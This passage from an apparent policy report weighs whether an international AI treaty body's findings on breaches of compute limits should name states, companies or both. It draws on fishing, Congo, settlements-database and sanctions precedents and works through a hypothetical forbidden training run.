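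It is less clear whether the reforms last or how much illegal fishing they prevent. Ghana and Panama both received second yellow cards a few years after the EU lifted their first. The EU lifted Thailand's warning in 2019, and in December 2024 the lower house of the Thai parliament voted to loosen the new law, under pressure from the fishing industry. Critics have also questioned the choice of countries. In the scheme's first 15 years, the Commission never warned China, which has the world's largest distant-water fleet. A smaller country might reasonably suspect that the EU prefers to warn governments that cannot retaliate.

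A group of seven West African countries asked the law of the sea tribunal what flag states owe them when foreign ships fish illegally in their waters. In its 2015 advisory opinion, the tribunal said due diligence requires a flag state to monitor its ships, make them carry proper markings, and set penalties high enough to deter offenders and take away their profits. If a coastal state reports a ship, the flag state must investigate and tell the coastal state what action it took.

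The tribunal added that the number of violations does not decide whether a flag state has been careless. A country with a large fleet could be diligent despite having many offenders, while one that ignored a report about its only offender could be in breach. An AI treaty body should be wary of ranking states by how many of their companies have broken the rules, since the United States and China would rank worst because they have the most developers. The tribunal also considered fishing agreements that the EU signs on behalf of its members. If a ship from an EU country breaks the rules under such an agreement, the EU itself may be liable for a lack of diligence, because its members have transferred the power to make these agreements to it.

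### The 2002 Congo panel

In the late 1990s several African armies fought in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and many of their officers profited from its diamonds, gold and coltan, an ore used in electronics. The UN Security Council set up a panel of experts to investigate. The panel's report of October 2002 recommended financial restrictions on 29 companies and 54 individuals, and travel bans on the same individuals. In a separate annex, it listed 85 companies that it considered in violation of the OECD's guidelines for multinational enterprises, including Barclays, De Beers and Anglo American.

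The guidelines are recommendations from governments to companies, so a company that ignores them does not break international law. Each participating government runs a national contact point, an office that hears complaints and tries to settle them. Some of the listed companies came from countries, such as South Africa, that had not joined the guidelines and so had no contact point.

The panel had interviewed witnesses and collected documents, but it could not compel anyone to testify. It said it had applied a reasonable standard of proof. The annex gave little more than each company's name, business and country, and did not identify which guideline the company had broken. Many companies complained that the panel had not contacted them before publication and that they could not answer such a vague charge. Two seabed mining companies made a similar complaint about the Seabed Authority's inquiry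 in 2026, but the Authority had at least questioned them privately.

In January 2003 the Security Council extended the panel's mandate and invited everyone the panel had already named to respond. The UN published the replies of those who agreed to publication, and the panel then held talks with many of the companies. In its final report, in October 2003, the panel sorted the names into five groups. It listed some cases as resolved and others as resolved on condition that a contact point monitored them. It referred a third group to contact points and a fourth to governments. Those who had never replied formed the fifth group.

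"Resolved" was a poor choice of word, because it could mean that the company had explained itself, promised to behave better or left the country. The panel also insisted that resolving a case did not invalidate its earlier findings. Companies that had done nothing wrong were therefore not clearly exonerated, while campaigners complained that others had escaped a proper investigation. The contact points often could not take matters further, because the panel had promised its sources confidentiality and was reluctant to hand over its files. The Security Council did not impose the sanctions the panel had recommended.

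A few cases did lead to a reasoned decision. In 2008 the British contact point found that DAS Air, a cargo airline on the 2002 list, had failed to check the source of the minerals it carried and had flown into the conflict zone despite a ban on such flights. The decision came nearly six years after the panel's report, and the airline had already gone out of business.

In 2005 the International Court of Justice held Uganda responsible for some of the same plunder. It found Uganda responsible for looting by its soldiers and for failing in its duty, as the occupying power in the district of Ituri, to stop private persons from looting there. It found no credible evidence that the Ugandan government had a policy of exploiting Congo's resources. In 2022 the Court awarded Congo $325 million, including $60 million for the lost resources. The Court had years of written argument and could test the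 panel's evidence against a Ugandan judicial inquiry, but it could not make orders against the traders who had bought the minerals.

### The database of companies linked to Israeli settlements

In March 2016 the UN Human Rights Council asked the UN human rights office to compile a database of companies involved in Israeli settlements in the occupied Palestinian territory. The International Court of Justice advised in 2004 and again in 2024 that the settlements breach international law, which Israel disputes.

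The Council took its criteria from a 2013 fact-finding mission, which had listed ten kinds of activity. These include supplying equipment to build settlements or demolish Palestinian homes, providing banking or transport that helps maintain the settlements, and using local land and water for business. The office lists a company if it has reasonable grounds to believe the company is substantially involved in one of these activities. A single sale of goods that later turned up in a settlement would not normally be enough.

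The office avoided the Congo panel's main mistake by writing to companies before it published their names. It told each company which activity it was concerned about and asked for corrections. Listed companies could ask to be removed by showing that they were no longer involved. The office said the database was neither a judicial process nor a legal judgement on the companies' conduct.

The first list came out in February 2020, three years later than the Council had wanted. The office initially reviewed more than 300 companies and named 112, of which 94 had their headquarters in Israel and 18 in six other countries. The list included the travel companies Airbnb, Booking.com and Expedia. In 2023 the office removed 15 names. In September 2025 it removed another seven and added 68, which brought the total to 158 companies from 11 countries. It had yet to review many other companies proposed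 for the list.

Israel's foreign minister called the first list a shameful surrender to those who wanted to hurt Israel, and the country suspended relations with the human rights office. The United States said the list would encourage boycotts. Both governments object that the Council has not requested a similar list for any other occupied territory, such as Western Sahara. Companies have made narrower objections. The German firm Heidelberg Materials, which the office added in 2025, said it was no longer active in the territory.

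Palestinian and international human rights groups mostly complain that the office has done too little. They objected to the delay, which they attributed to political pressure, and to the absence of companies they had reported. They also wanted the regular updates the Council had asked for. They reply to the charge that the list singles out one country by saying the Council should create more lists instead of abandoning this one. That is fair in principle, but the Council has not created more lists.

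Being listed in the database carries no penalty, but others can act on it. In 2021 the Norwegian pension fund KLP sold its shares in 16 companies linked to the settlements, citing the database. The American food company General Mills sold its stake in an Israeli joint venture in 2022 and was removed from the database the next year. Campaigners claimed victory, but the company said the sale fitted its business strategy. Airbnb announced in 2018 that it would stop listing homes in West Bank settlements, but reversed the decision five months later after lawsuits and threats of sanctions from American states. It was still in the database in 2025.

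The UN human rights office's database lists companies involved in Israeli settlements, but the office does not determine whether their home states have done anything wrong. In its 2024 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice said that states should take steps to prevent trade and investment that help maintain the settlements. A critic could use the database to ask what a government had done about its own companies, but the human rights office would need a separate mandate to judge the answer.

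### What a comparison can show

| Practice | Who was named | Main evidence | Chance to respond | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, CFC-11 | Nobody, in the parties' decisions | Air measurements, and an NGO's tests of products | Informal, at meetings of the parties | China tightened enforcement, and emissions fell |
| OECD review of Britain | The state, and BAE only as background | Official replies, interviews and court papers | Questionnaire, visit and draft report | A new bribery law, but no new Saudi investigation |
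| Fishing blacklists | The ship | Sightings, tracking and catch records | Mainly through the flag state | Loss of licences and port services |
| EU fishing warnings | The state | Commission visits and records | Published reasons and an action plan | Many new laws, some of them later weakened |
| Congo panel | 85 companies under the guidelines, and others for sanctions | Interviews and documents | Mostly after publication | Talks, "resolved" cases and few decisions |
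| Settlements database | 158 companies by 2025 | Public information and companies' replies | Before publication | Some removals and sales of shares |

The comparison is more useful for judging fairness than effectiveness. The Congo panel published its findings before hearing from those it named, and the UN then spent most of a year resolving their complaints. The human rights office gave notice before publishing its database, and the loudest objections are to the database's existence. Giving notice removes one good reason to distrust the findings, though it will not satisfy a government that rejects the whole exercise.

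It is hard to tell from six practices with different aims whether naming works. The CFC-11 case has the best data, because scientists measured the gas before and after the scandal. The parties did not name China, but a campaign group had publicly accused Chinese companies and leading newspapers had repeated the charge. The case therefore doesn't show that the parties were wise to stay silent, since nobody can say what would have happened if they had also named China, or if no one had.

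The EU's warnings have the clearest effect on legislation, probably in large part because they threaten the loss of a large export market. Every yellow card carries that threat, so the record doesn't show how much effect public criticism has on its own. Changes in law are also easier to measure than changes in fish stocks. It is similarly hard to tell how much the BAE case contributed to Britain's Bribery Act, because the OECD had been asking for a new law long before the case and domestic reformers wanted one too.

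The company lists are the weakest evidence. A company can drop off a list because it changed its behaviour, sold a subsidiary, went bankrupt or corrected a mistake, and another company may take over the business it leaves. The lists also grow when investigators get more money. The increase from 97 to 158 companies in the settlements database partly reflects a wider search, so it does not show that the first list failed.

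An AI treaty body could collect better evidence on the effect of naming if it began before it named anyone. It could count unregistered large computing clusters, for instance by comparing chip sales with national registers, and repeat the count after each published finding. Even then, a lower count might only mean that developers had become better at hiding clusters.

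## Whether findings on AI breaches should name companies, states or both

Past practice does not settle whom an AI treaty body should name, but the consequences of a finding narrow the choice. Governments can demand a remedy only from a state that has broken a duty, while cloud providers need to know which developer to turn away. Both consequences matter in the example of the 2,000 rented chips, where a company from State A used a reseller in State C to train a model above the treaty limit in a data centre in State B, and State D complained.

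### Consequences for a state

If B's regulator had ignored a warning about the run, the ILC's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001, reproduced by the National University of Singapore) would require B to make the data centre stop. B might also have to promise to staff an office that answers warnings at night.

Restitution, the first form of reparation, means restoring the situation that existed before the breach, which for an unlawfully trained model would mean deleting every copy. In a draft of its commentary, the International Law Commission (2001) explained that legal or political obstacles do not make restitution impossible, so the responsible state could not keep its copies merely because its parliament objected. But once a company has published the model's weights, nobody can retrieve every copy. Whether restitution is possible can also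 depend on the position of third parties, such as a hospital that bought the model in good faith.

Compensation covers damage that can be measured in money and is not a punishment. If the run harmed nobody, B would owe little or nothing, however careless it had been. For injuries that money cannot repair, a state owes satisfaction, such as an acknowledgement or an apology, though sometimes a tribunal's declaration is enough. In the *Saiga* case of 1999, the law of the sea tribunal awarded about $2.1 million over Guinea's arrest of an oil tanker, but held that declaring Guinea's conduct wrongful was adequate reparation for violating the flag state's own rights. After many AI breaches, the complaining state may get little more than a clearly worded finding.

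D can demand that B stop the breach even if D has lost nothing. It is less clear whether D could claim money for another state that the model had harmed. The Articles let D claim reparation on that state's behalf, but Oyarzábal (2026), in a July statement on compensation, listed this among the open questions.

D may also want to take countermeasures, such as suspending a promise in a trade agreement to admit B's cloud services. It would first have to call on B to comply and offer to negotiate, though it could take urgent steps to preserve its rights. The measures must be proportionate, temporary and, as far as possible, reversible, and they may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights. Only an injured state has a clear right to take countermeasures. D could argue that it is injured even without damage, because under the Articles a breach injures all the other parties if it radically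 changes their position. A forbidden training run might do that if the other parties were holding back only because everyone else was.

D can act without a finding, but if B turns out to have breached nothing, D will itself have broken the trade agreement. A finding that named only the company would not remove that risk.

The Articles leave the loss of treaty privileges to each treaty. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the governing council could require more monitoring of a violating state, make it give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which violators can lose access to peaceful nuclear technology. Violators of an AI treaty might similarly lose votes, technical help and the right to buy advanced chips from other parties. Suspending the training cap would be a poor response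 because it would permit more of the training that the treaty is meant to prevent.

### Consequences for a company

To convict the company after an international body's finding, state A, state B or both would have to prosecute it under their own laws, with evidence that their courts accept. The finding can still help a prosecutor, particularly if inspectors kept the data centre's logs in a form that a court could use.

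Governments can also impose sanctions on a company, such as freezing its assets or forbidding others to supply it. In January 2025 the United States put the Chinese developer Zhipu on its Entity List, so exporters need a licence to supply it with American technology. Zhipu still releases models, which shows that sanctions do not necessarily stop a developer, even when the country that dominates chip design imposes them. Sanctions would be harder to escape if every party to a treaty applied them.

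For an AI developer, losing access to computing power may be worse than a fine. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests revoking a violator's computing licences, making its chips deactivate themselves, or restricting its trade. Cloud providers could help enforce such penalties. Heim and colleagues propose that providers refer direct violations of reporting rules to regulators, and that regulators ask providers to confirm whether a developer has complied. But a provider in a country unconnected to the case cannot refuse to serve the violator if the finding identifies it only as "a company from State A".

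### How large a penalty would have to be

Suppose a company expects to gain $2 billion from a forbidden model and believes that inspectors have a one-in-four chance of catching it. If it cares only about money, and would keep the $2 billion even if the inspectors caught it, a penalty deters it only if:

penalty × 0.25 > $2 billion, so penalty > $8 billion

Confiscating the gain would help, but the court would still have to add a fine of more than $6 billion, because the company keeps the whole gain in the three out of four cases where nobody catches it. Few existing penalties are that large. The EU's AI Act generally caps fines on companies for the most serious violations at 7% of worldwide annual turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher. A company would need a turnover of about $114 billion before the cap reached $8 billion.

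A shell company cannot pay anywhere near this much. If it has $50 million, its expected loss at the same odds is $12.5 million, less than 1% of the expected gain. Even if inspectors were certain to catch it, it could lose only $50 million. The law therefore has to apply to the parent company and the people who control it, or require a large deposit before training begins. Directors may also fear prison even when their company has little money to lose.

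Better detection reduces the penalty required. If inspectors caught four out of five violators, any penalty above $2.5 billion would be enough. Catching the company before it finishes its model is better still. At the earlier price of $2 per chip per hour, a company that B stopped on day 12 would have spent about $1.2 million on chips and have no finished model to sell. But it could easily afford to try again in another country. To prevent that, other providers would need to know the names of the company and its owners.

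In the same example, if A owes no compensation because nobody suffered damage, a finding against A alone does not change the company's calculation unless A punishes the company or loses something the company needs, such as imported chips. The calculation is only illustrative, since real companies misjudge their chances and care about their reputations, but it suggests that a treaty should not rely mainly on fines.

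### The case for each option

A body that named only states would follow the treaty closely, since states are the parties that accepted its obligations. States also have the police and courts to deal with their own companies. The body could avoid holding something like a trial of a private company, and it would have less reason to publish business secrets. A government blamed in public also has a reason to find out which company caused the breach.

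This works only if the government then acts. If State A does nothing, providers elsewhere do not know whom to refuse, and the company can soon rent more chips. The approach can also be unfair to careful governments, because a report of a forbidden run in State B will sound like an accusation against B even if B's inspectors stopped it. The body could add that B had met its duties, but readers would still not know who committed the violation.

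Naming only companies avoids that problem and might be easier for governments to agree on. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require consensus between the United States and China, which might both accept a finding against a small developer, though not one against themselves. Providers and prosecutors would also get the company's name without having to wait for the end of a dispute about how well a government had supervised it.

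But naming only the company would let a negligent government escape responsibility. If B had ignored a warning, a finding about the company would not oblige B to fix its regulator, and the next customer could exploit the same weakness. A government might even blame a shell company to end an inquiry into its own laboratory. And because the treaty does not bind the company, the body could accurately find only that the company had exceeded the limit and, if a national court had ruled so, broken national law.

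If findings name both the state and the company, other states learn which government has to change its conduct, and cloud providers, chip sellers and insurers learn which company to avoid. The body issuing the findings can also clear a government of blame while identifying the company that deceived it. The main objections to naming companies are that the body may name the wrong one, damage a company's business or disclose its secrets.

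The body is likely to make mistakes if it makes many findings. If it named 40 companies and was 95% certain of each finding, it should expect to have wrongly accused two of them. International organisations are usually immune from suits in national courts, so those two companies might be unable to recover their losses.

The size of such losses is hard to predict. In March 2026, the US government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which company executives said could cost billions of dollars in lost business and reputational harm, according to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026). An appeals court accepted in April that the company would probably suffer some irreparable harm. But in its order, which appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the court also cited the chief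 executive's statement that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected, and some evidence that the company had benefited financially from refusing the Pentagon's terms. A finding that a company had secretly trained a forbidden model would probably do more damage than a public dispute over a contract.

A finding can name a company without revealing its secrets. The public needs to know who trained the model, where, when and with how many operations, but not the code, the data or the training method. If a trick hid the run from inspectors, the body should not reveal it until other data centres can detect it. The withheld details can go in a confidential annex for the authorities that need them.

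When the body can prove a serious breach, naming both the company and the state seems the best default. The finding should state separately what each did, and the company should have a fair chance to answer before the body names it.

### Safeguards for a named company

The best-known cases on this problem concern Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman. In October 2001 a UN Security Council committee listed him as an associate of Osama bin Laden, and the European Union froze his assets two days later. Nobody showed him the evidence or gave him a hearing. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the freeze as it applied to him, holding that EU measures must respect fundamental rights even when they carry out a Security Council resolution.

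The EU then obtained a short summary of the UN committee's reasons, sent it to Kadi for comment and kept him on its list. He sued again, and the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled for him in *Yassin Abdullah Kadi, Re* (2013), almost 12 years after he was first listed and nine months after the UN had removed his name. The court found most of the reasons detailed enough for Kadi to answer. But as the law journal note *Commission v. Kadi* explains, the authorities had produced no information or evidence to support those reasons once he challenged them.

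Companies can rely on similar rights. In 2004 Switzerland froze the assets of an Iraqi citizen, Khalaf Al-Dulimi, and his company, Montana Management, under UN sanctions on the former Iraqi regime. The European Court of Human Rights ruled by 15 votes to 2 that Switzerland had violated their right to a hearing, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Justice's *Switzerland breached European Convention in Al-Dulimi case* (2016). The Swiss court had checked only that their names were on the UN list. European Sanctions' *ECHR says Switzerland sanctions violated right to fair hearing* (2016) reports that the authorities should have made sure the listings were not arbitrary.

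These judgments give governments a practical reason to insist on fair procedures. An AI treaty body would depend on national authorities to seize models, cancel licences and freeze money. If companies had no chance to respond to its findings, courts in Europe and perhaps elsewhere could overturn those measures.

The first safeguard is notice. In Kadi's case, the court allowed an authority to give notice of a first listing at the time of the decision or as soon as possible afterwards, since an earlier warning could let the person move the money. Similarly, a company that expects a visit from an AI inspectorate could copy its weights elsewhere. But inspectors can stop a run and seal the chips without announcing whose they are. They can therefore issue the urgent order without warning and wait for the company's reply before publishing its name.

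The company must also know the case against it. The court required "individual, specific and concrete reasons". It rejected one allegation, that Kadi had owned several firms in Albania that passed money to extremists, as too vague because it did not identify the firms, the extremists or the dates. An accusation that a developer "has used foreign data centres to evade the limit" would also be too vague. The notice should identify the data centre, the dates, the chips and the estimated number of operations, and explain how the inspectors reached that estimate.

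Some of the evidence may come from an intelligence agency that refuses to reveal its source. Under the 2013 judgment, the court may examine secret evidence and decide whether there is good reason to withhold it. If so, the person may receive a summary, and the court considers whether the person's inability to reply fully makes the evidence less convincing. If the authority withholds its evidence even from the court, the judges decide on what they have. An AI treaty could give this task to a few reviewers with security clearance. If a government withholds its evidence even from them, it should not expect the body to name a company based on that evidence.

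A right to reply is especially useful in technical disputes. In August 2026 a California judge, Rita Lin, ruled that one of the two designations of Anthropic was unlawful, partly because the company had no notice or chance to respond. The Pentagon's risk assessment rested on a "core misunderstanding" of the technology that the company could have "readily dispelled", according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). An AI inspectorate could make a similar mistake, such as counting a customer's weather simulations as AI training.

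A month later, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rested on a different statute. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court rejected the company's due process argument. According to Anthropic's petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority thought an earlier hearing "would not have affected" the decision. The company has asked for a rehearing, and in November the government urged the full court to refuse, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

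An AI treaty body should follow the California approach. An official who has already decided is unlikely to judge well whether a reply would have made a difference, and a hearing does little harm once the run has stopped. The body must also examine the reply carefully and impartially, as the EU court required of the authority. The court placed the burden of proof on the authority because it is hard to prove a negative. A developer, for example, could hardly prove that it has no hidden cluster anywhere in the world.

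That burden could tempt a guilty company to say nothing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that a treaty could either presume a violation from a refusal to cooperate or define the refusal itself as a procedural violation. The second option is safer for a finding that names a company, because the body could report that the company had withheld its logs without claiming to know what was in them.

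People who did not take part in the investigation should review the finding and have the power to annul it. The UN created an Ombudsperson in 2009 to examine requests for removal from the sanctions list that had included Kadi, but the sanctions committee kept the final decision. The EU court thought the improved procedure still fell short of effective judicial protection. It also recognised that an annulment can help restore a person's reputation, so an AI treaty body should publish an annulment as prominently as the original finding.

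A company that did break the rules should also have a way off the list, for example by deleting the model, paying its penalties and accepting audits for two years. The public record should distinguish this kind of removal from an annulment, to avoid the confusion that followed when the UN's Congo panel called its cases "resolved". Entries should expire unless the body gives reasons for renewing them, and selling the company to a relative of its owner should not be enough to get it removed.

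All this has to happen quickly. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets deadlines in hours and days, in the hope that governments will wait for a ruling before acting on their own. A company cannot prepare a full defence in that time, so the body could decide in stages. It could rule within two days on whether a run must stop, then give the company ten days to answer the case against it and decide on publication within 30 days. A reviewer could have another 60 days. That would be far quicker than the seabed inquiry, where the companies may wait more than a year for the explanation that the tribunal ordered in July 2026.

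### A finding in four parts

The body could divide each finding into four parts: what happened and who did it, whether the conduct was a state's own act, whether each state met its own duties, and what must happen next and by when. Each part requires different evidence, so doubt about one need not weaken the others.

In the 2,000-chip example, suppose Company X told the data centre's operator that it was doing two unrelated runs on 1,000 chips each. Each run appeared to reach half the limit on day 15, which set off an automatic warning. The operator investigated, discovered on day 16 that both runs were training a single model, and told B's regulator. A had forbidden its companies to exceed the limit abroad and required them to declare large foreign rentals, but X had declared nothing. C did not require resellers to identify their customers.

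| Part of the finding | If B acted promptly | If B ignored the warning |
|---|---|---|
| What happened and who did it | Company X of State A trained one model on 2,000 chips in State B and disguised the work as two runs. It used about 1.09 × 10²⁴ operations in 16 days. The limit is 10²⁴. | Company X of State A trained one model on 2,000 chips in State B and disguised the work as two runs. It used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations in 44 days. The limit is 10²⁴. |
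| Whether it was a state's act | The evidence does not show that any state instructed, directed or controlled the run, or adopted it as its own. | The evidence does not show that any state instructed, directed or controlled the run, or adopted it as its own. |
| Whether each state met its duties | A met its duties. B met its duties, because its regulator stopped the run within four hours of the warning and told A the next day. C did not, because it let resellers hide their customers. | A met its duties. B did not, because its regulator received the warning on day 16 and let the run continue for 28 days. C did not, because it let resellers hide their customers. |
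| Remedy and deadline | Within 7 days, A and B must ensure the deletion of every copy they can reach, except one sealed copy for the prosecution. Within 90 days, A must report on its case against X. Within 180 days, C must make resellers identify their customers. | A, B and C must do the same by the same dates. Within 30 days, B must also acknowledge its breach, explain its inaction and open an office that answers warnings at all hours. If it does not, the parties will vote on suspending its right to buy advanced chips. |

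A has to act even though it did nothing wrong. Its duty to have the model deleted would come from the treaty's rules on unlawful models, and A's own law would require X to delete it. If a letter later showed that A's defence ministry had ordered the run, the wording on attribution would let the body reopen that part without revising its account of what happened.

In the second version, nearly two-thirds of the training took place after B's regulator received the warning. This strengthens the finding against B but does not settle how much B would owe if the model later caused damage. B could argue that the smaller model that existed on day 16 would have caused the same harm.

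The dates also affect whether B is in breach. Under the ILC Articles, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event occurs. If the operator had warned B on day 12 and X had stopped of its own accord on day 14, the run would never have passed the limit. B's regulator would have been just as careless, but B would not have breached its duty to prevent the run. To cover such near misses, the treaty would need a separate duty to respond to warnings.

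The body should be able to vote separately on the parts of a finding about the company and the state, so that a dispute about the state does not delay the warning about the company. Governments might always approve the part about the company and block the part about the state, so a state whose conduct is at issue should have no vote on that part. If the other states still cannot agree, the body should publish the inspectors' account of when each warning arrived and what the government did about it.

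### When to withhold the company's name

The body should not publish a company's name while the company still has time to reply or while its role is uncertain. If someone used stolen account details to rent the chips, the account holder is a victim, and the finding should refer to an unidentified customer. The finding should also not name a business that took part without knowing what was happening. The finding in the example does not name the reseller in C, because C's law let it keep its customers secret and nothing shows that it knew about the run.

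Naming a guilty company can sometimes cause harm. If X's weights are still on a poorly protected server, publishing its name could lead thieves to them. It could also warn suspects before a police search, or expose a whistleblower at a firm with ten employees. The body should then delay publication until the police have made the search or someone has secured the weights. Meanwhile, it can confidentially tell the governments involved and any cloud provider that needs to refuse the company service.

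Findings on a small breach may not need to name anyone publicly if the developer reported and corrected the breach itself. A university that slightly exceeded the limit because it miscounted the computing used to train someone else's base model would be a good candidate for anonymity. Anonymity would encourage others to come forward, and voluntary reports may reveal breaches that inspectors would have missed. A developer that reports itself only after inspectors have asked for its logs should not remain anonymous.

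Embarrassment or a fall in the share price should not be enough to delay naming a company, since almost every company could claim it. Governments will also be tempted to say that naming their leading developer would endanger national security. The independent reviewers should decide requests for delay, limit any delay to perhaps 30 days and require fresh reasons for an extension. The parts of the finding about states should still appear on time, unless they would identify the company.
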